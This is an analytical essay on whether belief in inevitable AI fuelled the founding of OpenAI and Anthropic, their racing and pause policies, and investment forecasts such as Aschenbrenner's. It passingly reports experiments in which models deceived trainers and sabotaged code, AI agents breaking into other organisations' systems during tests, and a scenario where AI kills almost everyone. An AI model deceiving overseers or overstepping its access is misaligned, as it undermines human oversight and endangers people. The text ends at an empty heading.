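In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is high enmity, the condition in which a leader risks most by being careful. Musk's rule about competitors could also easily lead a lab to sprint by mistake. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was much calmer. He replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing, and that solving the one problem Musk had in mind would not be enough. If Mallaby is right, OpenAI did sprint by mistake years later, when it hurried out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar.

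By 2017 the records are mainly about money. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) traces this shift to OpenAI's work on a program that played the video game Dota, which needed far more computing power than the team had expected. In July 2017 Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He believed that AGI might eventually need less than $10 billion of hardware. When the program beat the world's best players one-on-one that August, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, setting up a company that could take investors' money.

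The founders then fell out over who would control it. Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They said they shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, but that Musk's terms would allow Musk himself to become a dictator. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk ended the talks within ten minutes of receiving the message.

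In January 2018, Musk said that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he soon suggested attaching it to Tesla, his car company. He left the board the next month. Brockman preferred to expand OpenAI. Describing their fundraising, he said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might really arrive within ten years, and that those people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. This is first-hand evidence that a forecast of AGI helped to attract money. But these people were keener to invest than to donate, so the hope of profit also played a part.

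### The critics and the $30 million grant

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a large following among rationalists, published "Should AI Be Open?" on his blog six days after OpenAI's launch. OpenAI had promised to share AI widely so that no one could monopolise it. Alexander thought this sensible if AI improves gradually and people can control it easily. But he warned that in a "hard takeoff", where a system goes from modest to overwhelming ability very fast, openness would give the most careless developer everything the most careful one knows. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the same warning, because sharing everything removes the leader's lead.

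OpenAI's leaders heard the argument within weeks. On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance whom the *OpenAI Email Archives* do not name sent Musk the essay and warned him that his approach might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded it, and Sutskever answered in less than an hour. He did not dispute the scenario. He proposed that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI, but share its research for now, partly to attract recruits. Musk replied, "Yup". They had agreed on how much to publish, but nobody in the exchange asked whether a second laboratory was a good idea.

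Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's early researchers, raised a related problem in January 2018, when he was working at Tesla and advising Musk. He wrote that OpenAI might be "making things worse" by giving Google its advances for free if it kept publishing without being able to seriously compete.

By then the safety community had helped fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that relies mainly on Moskovitz's fortune and is a major funder of AI safety work, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, rather than from the research the money would pay for.

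Ben Hoffman, a rationalist writer, replied that spring with an essay called "OpenAI makes humanity less safe". He told the story as a parable in which good people warned of a danger, rich people listened and gave money to solve it, and the money made the problem worse. Torres made the same basic charge seven years later, in 2024.

Open Philanthropy can fairly reply that OpenAI was already more than a year old at the time of the grant. The grant can't have caused its founding, and refusing would not have closed it. But the amount was still significant. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) puts donations to OpenAI at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. If the second figure includes Open Philanthropy's money, the grant could be as much as a third of it.

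The foundation paid for influence over OpenAI, but on the largest governance decision of those years, whether to move towards a for-profit, it seems at most to have delayed the outcome. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a September 2017 note by Shivon Zilis, an adviser close to Musk. Altman had told her that "Holden was irked" by the move and had perhaps offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a non-profit. Altman mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. OpenAI did remain a non-profit that autumn, chiefly because the founders could not agree on terms with Musk, but in March 2019 it announced a company with capped profits.

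### Promises of cooperation

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

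Brockman had already expressed the idea in January, in the same message to Musk about expanding. He wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a close race. The message was private, so he probably meant it, but he made the point under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool.

The promise has a serious weakness because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values. Its founders would have yielded to a project they trusted, but they had spent two years telling one another that the main rival they were racing might create a dictatorship. OpenAI also makes a version of the replacement argument in the charter, where it states that it must be at the forefront of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI turns out, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.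 A company that accepts this argument has to keep up with the leaders until it stops competing.

In April 2026, *The New Yorker* reported that Page Hedley, whom Dario Amodei had hired at OpenAI, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories in 2017 to avert an arms race. Someone on the safety-minded side of the company had therefore suggested an alternative to racing before OpenAI wrote its charter. The emails suggest that distrust of rivals made such a coalition difficult. The industry already had a joint body, the Partnership on AI, but Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder".

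### Altman's thanks to Yudkowsky

In February 2023, eight years after the email to Musk, Altman wrote the post that credited Yudkowsky with accelerating AGI more than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI. Alton's *The end is nigh* quotes the most specific claim, that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman also said that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, drops the "might" and says Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel.

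Altman's post is useful testimony because he was there when OpenAI began, but he also had an interest in the story. If the leading critic of AI companies is the man who inspired them, his criticism looks confused, and some of the responsibility moves from the people who built the technology to the person who warned about it. None of the 2015 messages between Altman and Musk in the archive mentions Yudkowsky. The post is also open to an objection Altman himself made to Hagey's biography of him, *The Optimist*. He complained about the "warping of history" when people credit one person with a company or a technological revolution, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*.

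Altman could also be right in a more indirect way. The same review describes Thiel as a mentor of both Altman and Yudkowsky, and Hagey traces the idea of OpenAI partly to Thiel and Altman's conversations about DeepMind's progress. If Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get its first funding, and DeepMind's progress inside Google alarmed Altman, then Yudkowsky contributed to OpenAI, though only through an introduction at a conference.

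Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch did so much harm that everything else its founders have done is negligible by comparison. He seems to think it wrecked an early spirit of cooperation among AI researchers. Some members of the community respond with the replacement argument. They say that without DeepMind and OpenAI, AGI would have come from the finance industry or from a big technology company that cared only about profit, which would have been worse.

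### Fear of Google, ambition and excitement

OpenAI's founders most often said that they started it because they feared Google, and they said so in private as well as in public. In April 2016 Musk wrote to an aide that AI's power must not end up with "any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI". His fear was partly personal, because he was shocked that Page thought it "speciesist" to worry that AI might replace humanity. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) begins its history of the AI boom at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, which Page attended. Nothing the two men said there can have started OpenAI, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June.

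China can't have started the race either. The released emails first mention the Chinese government in July 2017, when Musk worried that it would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He was thinking of theft from a laboratory that already existed. The LessWrong reviewer of Mallaby's book concludes that Altman and Musk set off a race for reasons that seem unrelated to China, and suspects that people use China to justify a competition they want anyway.

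OpenAI's founders had motives besides fear of Google, since they weren't content to let just any trustworthy person or group control AGI. Musk's terms in 2017 would have given him much of the power he feared Hassabis would have, and two of Altman's colleagues said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman recalling that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him "because I was saying I wanted to start an AGI effort". Ten years later, he may well like to remember himself as early, but if he remembers correctly, he wanted to build AGI some months before he asked Musk whether anyone could stop it.

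Excitement explains the scientists' motives better than it explains Altman's or Musk's. Sutskever hardly mentioned danger in his long message of July 2017. He argued that the oldest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been "right all along" and had only lacked fast enough computers. He predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing theorem, and that AGI might follow a few years later. Mallaby records a similar feeling in Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher. When Bostrom asked Hinton why he did AI research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "But the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

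These motives are compatible, and none of them depends on the premise that powerful AI is inevitable. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind more than a year before Altman wrote to him, and Altman apparently already wanted a project of his own. But without the premise, neither man had a good answer to the obvious objection that people who think AI might destroy humanity shouldn't build it. The premise probably made it easier to justify OpenAI to themselves and to the safety-minded researchers they hoped to hire, though the emails don't show whether they would have gone ahead without it.

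## What Anthropic's stated reasons and conduct show

Anthropic's founders had more to justify than OpenAI's, since they left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its approach to safety and then started a competitor to build the same technology. Their fullest early justification is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*. It came out in March 2023, two years after the company's founding and just over three months after ChatGPT, so it is a retrospective account, unlike the OpenAI emails.

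### The founding argument

Anthropic's reasoning has four steps:

1. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. In 2023 the largest models still cost far less to train than the Large Hadron Collider cost to build, so there was plenty of room to continue. AI might therefore match people at most intellectual work within about a decade.
2. Nobody knows how to make a very powerful system behave well reliably, and competition may lead companies or countries to deploy one anyway.
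3. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Safety researchers therefore need "frontier" models. They also need to develop them in-house, because an ordinary customer can't look inside a model or retrain it freely.
4. So somebody should run an organisation that can build large models and also puts safety first.

The forecast in the first step is weaker than the inevitability premise. Anthropic wrote that progress "might slow or halt" but would probably continue. It thought its overall picture was more likely right than wrong, and admitted that working on AI might have biased it. In a footnote, it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within ten years at more than 10%. These claims are about what computing power can do, with little about who would pay for it.

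*Core views* never quite claims that others will build powerful AI if Anthropic abstains, but its argument needs that claim. It worries that too much caution would leave safety researchers working on systems "far behind the frontier", which assumes that someone else is advancing it. The missing premise appears later, as a conditional, in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants its model Claude to have. There Anthropic calls its existence a calculated bet, reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This is the replacement argument, and it depends on powerful AI coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.

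In 2023 Anthropic also described what it would do if AI development had to stop. In its pessimistic scenario, making advanced AI safe is essentially impossible, and Anthropic's role would be to prove this and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems. In a slightly better scenario, those institutions might halt AI progress while safety research caught up. Such a plan would be useless if nobody could ever stop AI. Anthropic's stated position was that one company could not stop AI by declining to build it, but that institutions acting together might.

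### What would count against it

The premise that AI will arrive anyway would look weaker if companies with enough money and talent had declined to build the largest models until a safety-minded team went first, or if an agreement to slow down had held. Anthropic's evidence in 2023 was technical. In 2019 its future founders had thought that AI might stall at tasks such as logical reasoning, and it had since overcome several of these barriers. But part of this evidence that progress would continue came from the founders' own work, because they had worked out the "scaling laws" that relate computing power to performance and had led the training of GPT-3.

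Good safety research on small or old models would count against the second premise, that such research needs frontier models. *Core views* describes some. Interpretability, which means working out how a network computes its answers, had so far succeeded on vision models and small language models. Anthropic also planned to study deception by deliberately training it into models too weak to be dangerous. But it said that Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles, works only on large models. A large model need not be among the best in the world, so a laboratory one generation behind could do much of this work, though it could study some dangers only after its rivals had released models that posed them.

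The third premise is that a careful leader can set norms for the industry. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", a phrase that does not appear in *Core views*. He told *Time* in 2024 that Anthropic would commit not to release models above certain levels of capability without adequate protections, that competitors would feel pressure to do the same, and that governments might eventually make it law. It would count against this premise if rivals ignored the example or copied only its wording, or if Anthropic lowered its own standards to keep up.

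In *Anthropic*, a note from April 2023, the software designer Andy Matuschak complained that Anthropic had not discussed incentives or how its actions would affect other laboratories. He thought that founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a company claiming it would resist them owed readers a long explanation. He also quoted "Oliver at Lightcone", evidently Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs LessWrong. Habryka did not think Anthropic's plan was doomed, but he thought it relied on trusting its leaders. Without that trust, he said, the company was just "adding another player to an AI arms race".

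Anthropic's answer to concerns about its incentives is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors. Amodei still cited the trust as a check on the company in 2026. Its choices have included Reed Hastings of Netflix and Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent. Both are known for building large technology businesses, so neither is an obvious person to tell a company to grow more slowly.

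The argument also requires that Anthropic's entry not speed up other developers too much. Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It called the trade-off difficult but did not estimate how large the effect might be.

### The conversation in 2013

Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI long before he had a company to defend. On 27 October 2013, when he was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he and Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Yudkowsky to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, also took part. MIRI published a summary. The participants edited and paraphrased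 the 62-page transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, so its wording is not exact.

Most of the conversation was about whether engineers must design safety in from the beginning. Amodei was less alarmed than Yudkowsky, and suggested that whether an AI is safe might be correlated with whether it works at all. They mentioned the speed of AI development only in passing.

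Amodei himself brought up the objection that well-meant work can hasten AI, about seven years before he co-founded Anthropic. He and Steinhardt were trying to make science more honest, and he had heard Yudkowsky say this might be bad because better science would speed up AI relative to the work of making it friendly. Yudkowsky partly withdrew the claim. He said the case was harder to make about scientific debate in particular, though news of academic growth now left him with mixed feelings. This version of the objection was more extreme than the one critics later used against Amodei.

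Slowing down came up only as a hypothetical. Yudkowsky said that a question-answering system with no goals of its own might be possible, but would take about 50 years longer to develop than friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that there were many approaches to try "if we get to convince the whole world to stop building AI". Nobody took this up. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky was ruling out the slower design because something easier would happen first, and Yudkowsky said "More or less, yes." The participants set aside a slow option because they expected a faster one to come first, which shows that they were already assuming powerful AI was inevitable, though nobody argued for it.

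Karnofsky came closest to proposing restraint. He said that people had sometimes agreed not to use a dangerous technology in certain ways until everyone was ready, often with governments taking control of it. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians would understand the danger of AI. Citing Szilard, he expected that a letter like Einstein's would get nowhere now. Amodei was more hopeful, pointing out that NASA took the risk of asteroids seriously. He also believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. According to MIRI's summary, Amodei and Karnofsky thought it relatively easy to rally people behind safety issues, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. By 2026 Amodei sounded much more like Yudkowsky on this point.

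Two parts of Anthropic's later argument appear in the Open Philanthropy transcript, although neither came from Amodei. Yudkowsky thought civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser admitted that people reasonably asked how a non-profit could build friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI. Anthropic's solution was to become a company with investors. Karnofsky wanted to leave the hardest problems until researchers could experiment on better AI in a laboratory "where you're able to poke your AI". That resembles Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models, but Karnofsky expected the better AI to come along by itself and did not suggest that safety researchers should hurry to build it.

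In July 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, told the blogger Jeff Kaufman that safety research should also be useful as ordinary machine-learning research, according to Kaufman's summary, *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017). Amodei thought the risk would be much higher if AGI came soon and needed only extensions of existing methods and a lot of scaling. Within three years he was helping to show how well scaling worked. If he thought that route was both dangerous and likely, he had a reason to build AGI before others did, but his work also showed them how to pursue it.

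### How close to the frontier

In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT started the boom, and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic showed real restraint in giving up a chance to start the boom itself, and doing so was probably expensive.

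But the company was describing one decision and promised nothing about the next model. Some early supporters understood that Anthropic would avoid going clearly beyond the best public models and would compete on safety and reliability instead. After it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, people on LessWrong argued about whether it had broken a promise. Their evidence was mostly recollections of private conversations. *Core views* contains no such pledge, so critics can use it to show at most that Anthropic encouraged that expectation.

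The restraint did not last. In April 2023, one month after *Core views*, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend a billion dollars over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best AI at the time. In October 2024, the company was among the first to release a model that could operate a computer by itself. Some critics inside the safety community call Anthropic's leading researchers moderate accelerationists because of choices like these. The same critics concede that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI, and that its releases up to 2024 were not major advances on the best existing models.

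That concession is now out of date. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved that AI models were strategically important tools. He can argue that this supports being at the frontier, since such evidence persuades people in a way that forecasts don't, and he found policymakers unusually open to action afterwards. But every rival company and government saw the same demonstration, which advertised the technology much as ChatGPT had.

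### The race to the top and the pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company would pause development if a model became dangerous before the protections against it were ready. OpenAI published a comparable framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. This is the best evidence that rivals follow Anthropic's example, but Anthropic was not the only influence. ARC Evals, a small non-profit that tested AI models and later became METR, had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

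Amodei says that other companies have adopted aspects of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, but he doesn't give names or dates. In mid-2025 Anthropic began to run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI introduced similar protections with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies' models were approaching the same danger, so OpenAI might have done this without Anthropic's example.

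Amodei himself doubts that good examples are enough. In a January 2026 essay, quoted at length in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that some companies have no bioweapon classifiers and that nothing obliges the others to keep theirs. He fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove them to save money. He also expects the commercial race to make it increasingly hard to deal with "autonomy risks", his term for AI acting against human intentions, and says "the only solution is legislation". This is a large concession, because he had hoped to improve the industry by competing in it.

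In February 2026, a month after that essay, Anthropic weakened its own policy. The third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor and Transformer reported. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and it relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new policy follows much the same logic as Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

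OpenAI had moved in this direction first, saying in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So companies copied both precautions and exemptions from one another, or at least adopted them one after another.

Amodei gives a partial defence in a footnote to his June essay. He says a company that fixes its safety requirements in advance is likely to put 95% of its compliance effort into requirements that turn out to matter very little, while it discovers large risks that nobody had listed. That is a good reason to revise the requirements, but it doesn't explain why the company should no longer promise to stop when its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic needs the replacement argument to explain that. The argument may be correct, but it was just as available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The race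 to the top was supposed to make pausing easier by getting rivals to accept the same limits, and by 2026 it evidently had not done so.

### From "probably" to "inevitable"

Amodei's public language about inevitability became stronger over the same period. His October 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", is mainly about the good that powerful AI could do in medicine, economic growth and other fields, but it also explains why Anthropic usually talked more about risks. The basic development of the technology and many of its benefits seemed inevitable to him because market forces were driving them, whereas people could still change the risks. He used this premise to decide where effort would do the most good, and on that view, working to slow AI down looks like a poor use of time.

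"The Adolescence of Technology" followed on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that humanity is entering a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and that real danger is considerably closer than it was in 2023. He also wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build it, others would, and that if the democracies all stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw a path only to "a slight moderation" of the pace, by denying those countries advanced chips so that the democracies could use some of their lead to build more carefully.

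In 2023 Anthropic planned to sound the alarm so that institutions could halt AI if necessary. Three years later its chief executive rejected the joint action that might halt it. His position is the strongest version of the inevitability premise, which Altman had put to Musk in 2015. It is a claim about politics, so scaling laws cannot establish it.

In the same essay, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei warning that the view that doom is inevitable is "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Amodei doesn't ask whether the view that nobody can slow AI is also self-fulfilling, although it is the more obvious candidate. If the head of a leading AI company tells officials that slowing down is untenable, they have one more reason not to try it.

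Mowshowitz's main complaint is similar. He thinks Amodei describes a path that could kill everyone, then offers hardly any measures that would burden the industry much, and doesn't even propose that governments build the capacity to slow down later. Quartz took the essay to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it, and described Amodei's platform as "a podium built out of venture capital". Mowshowitz also thought the essay was good in many respects, preferred its candour about danger to Altman's writing, and found it consistent with what Amodei had said before. He thinks people should already have taken Anthropic's commitment to racing into account.

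He quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In *Core views*, Anthropic said that it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. In 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. Stewart's comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier statement was about how Anthropic should behave and the later one was mainly about what governments should impose on everybody. Amodei says he treats these differently because government rules can destroy economic value and coerce people who may turn out to be right. But the next month Anthropic relaxed its voluntary limits too, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

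In June 2026 Amodei proposed that qualified outsiders test the most powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed, much as it can ground an unsafe airliner. He added that stronger measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon. His proposal would mostly not limit the pace of training, though a company has less reason to build a model it expects the government to block.

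The essay also bears on the charge that safety advocates discouraged attempts to slow AI. Amodei says that for several years Anthropic and many other advocates focused on disclosure laws, limits on chip exports and data about jobs. He writes that these were not enough, but "they have felt like all that was possible". Mowshowitz says that Anthropic used the case for minimal intervention against modest laws, including SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risks. Amodei replies that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have missed them. That is reasonable, but he also says that the measures policymakers are now considering are at least a year behind the technology, which is an obvious consequence of having waited.

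### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. If he gave up money to say this, his warning is more credible than one from an executive whose company may benefit from seeming powerful, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic accelerated the race. Amodei has put the chance of things going wrong at perhaps 10% or 20%, so he and Coxon may disagree less about the danger than about whether to keep working on AI. Anthropic's reasoning applies to employees as well as to companies, because a worried researcher who leaves may make room for one who worries less, but Coxon evidently did not think that was reason enough to stay.

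On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. His promise is the fastest and most clearly dated case of a rival copying Anthropic. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

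The new position is compatible with *Core views*, which never said that companies or governments could not slow AI by acting together, and Anthropic still was not offering to slow down alone. The new position is much harder to reconcile with January's essay. If pacing means only the slight moderation that Amodei already thought possible, he has changed only his emphasis. But he had wanted to make that moderation possible by holding authoritarian countries back, and global cooperation presumably requires their agreement. He seems to have revised the stronger premise, that even joint action must fail, and kept the weaker one, that no single company can stop AI.

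Altman may have been readier to agree in September than in January, because by then AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, Amodei may have been right in January about what rivals would accept. But if Altman would have agreed in January, Amodei's claim that slowing was untenable helped to delay the attempt by eight months.

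## Whether forecasts of imminent AI drew investment

Amodei used a forecast of powerful AI to explain why Anthropic had to build it, while Aschenbrenner used a similar forecast to raise money. He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, and launched a hedge fund with the same name that year. If predictions of imminent AGI attract capital, the effect should be easiest to see in his fund.

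He came out of the safety community. According to Fortune, he co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism chapter and worked for the charity of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. He then joined the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. Many members of the safety community now dislike what he did, and some safety researchers felt that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch.

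### What *Situational Awareness* predicts and what it urges

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) measures AI progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power used to train the best models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, slightly more than tripling, and that better algorithms increase what the same hardware can do by about the same factor. Together, these gains multiply "effective compute" by ten every year, and he expects it to grow about 100,000-fold between GPT-4 and the end of 2027. He also expects progress from "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a chatbot use tools.

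The link between computing power and ability is less exact. Growth of about this size separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, which he compares to a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that another such jump could produce a model that does the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and says this requires only believing in straight lines on a graph. Hundreds of millions of these systems might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and take AI far beyond human ability.

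Bigger models need bigger clusters of chips. In the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner estimates that GPT-4's cluster cost about $500 million. He extends the trend to a cluster in about 2030 that would cost over a trillion dollars and need more than a fifth of America's current electricity production. He thinks AGI would probably take a cluster costing $100 billion or less.

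In the essay, Aschenbrenner also urges AI companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies. He wants the United States to relax climate commitments and permitting rules so that companies can power the clusters with natural gas at home instead of building them in the Gulf. He expects a government project to take over the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, and argues that it should.

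His predictions and his recommendations are hard to separate. He writes that the shortage of electricity "can, must, and will be solved", which combines a claim about feasibility, a demand and a forecast. He also presents the investment as inevitable, writing that "One way or another, this massive scaleup is happening". By the end of the chapter, he treats only the location of the clusters as undecided.

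### How the dated forecasts have fared

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), Philipp Dubach graded the essay's forecasts on evidence up to 21 May 2026. He found that most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, while most of the political ones had failed or gone into reverse. Newer figures mostly support his findings. They include investment estimates in Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) and measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI.

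| Forecast in June 2024 | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| World AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and over $1 trillion in 2027 | Four companies alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Axios reports estimates above $1 trillion for 2027 |
| A training cluster drawing about 1 gigawatt in 2026 | The largest AI data centre had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September |
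| A big technology company earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Google had not reached this by May, according to Dubach |
| Models master GPQA, a graduate-level science test, within a generation or two | The best score rose from about 60% to 94.3% |
| A government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Still open, but by May there was no merger of laboratories and Congress had not voted the money |

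Investment has exceeded his forecast. According to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Some of that spending is unrelated to AI, but the totals also exclude AI investment by other companies and countries.

The largest data centre is roughly on the schedule Aschenbrenner predicted, but its successors may be late. He projected that the largest cluster's power would grow tenfold every two years, which means doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest data centre's power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a 10-gigawatt site would arrive around the middle of 2029, rather than in 2028 as he expected.

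Revenue has fallen short of his forecast. A review from March 2026, written largely by an AI model, called this his clearest miss. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is well short of $100 billion, but he assumed revenue would double every six months, so an error of less than a factor of two is small.

Spending on AI ran ahead of schedule while revenue fell behind. If companies had only been reinvesting what their AI customers paid them, spending should have fallen behind too. Part of the spending must therefore rest on what companies expect AI to earn later, so beliefs about the future did bring in money. It is harder to establish whose beliefs they were.

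His other forecasts have a mixed record. In 2024 he warned that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, one of the essay's main points according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Dubach says Chinese companies instead caught up by reading papers and reverse-engineering other people's methods, but the forecast is hard to grade because successful spying might never become public. Dubach thinks the essay's optimism about controlling AI has held up worst, because later experiments found models deceiving their trainers and sabotaging code.

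The forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 could still come true. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the rating, and people still supervised the work.

### *AI 2027* and whether intent matters

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, makes a similar forecast but draws the opposite lesson. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI the year before, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It tells a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 while a Chinese rival follows close behind. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills almost everybody in about 2030. In the other, the company slows down long enough to get its AI under control.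 *AI 2027* says that it does not recommend the second ending and disagrees with much of what people do in it.

The difference in intent hardly matters to someone choosing shares, because both texts imply that demand for chips and electricity will soar. It may matter more to someone running an AI company. *Situational Awareness* emphasises what happens if China wins, whereas the race in *AI 2027* ends badly whoever is ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, these two messages have opposite effects on a competitor's behaviour.

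*AI 2027* invited readers to argue with its scenario and offered prizes for alternatives, which should make it less likely that everyone plans around a single story. Critics of the race worry more about how the forecast affects the people who read it. When the team behind it discussed self-fulfilling forecasts later in 2025, they addressed a different worry, that AI models trained on stories about treacherous AI might become treacherous, and said it did not concern them much.

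Soon after Aschenbrenner's essay came out, Anton Leicht pointed out in *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'* that company leaders who believe its predictions will change their plans, and that this could reduce investment. If spies will target any company that gets close to AGI, and the government will take AGI away from whoever builds it, a private investor has little reason to fund it. Leicht also suspected that the next few generations of models would not earn enough to keep investors interested. Both objections were sensible in 2024, but the spending since then suggests that neither deterred many investors.

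### What Aschenbrenner's fund paid for

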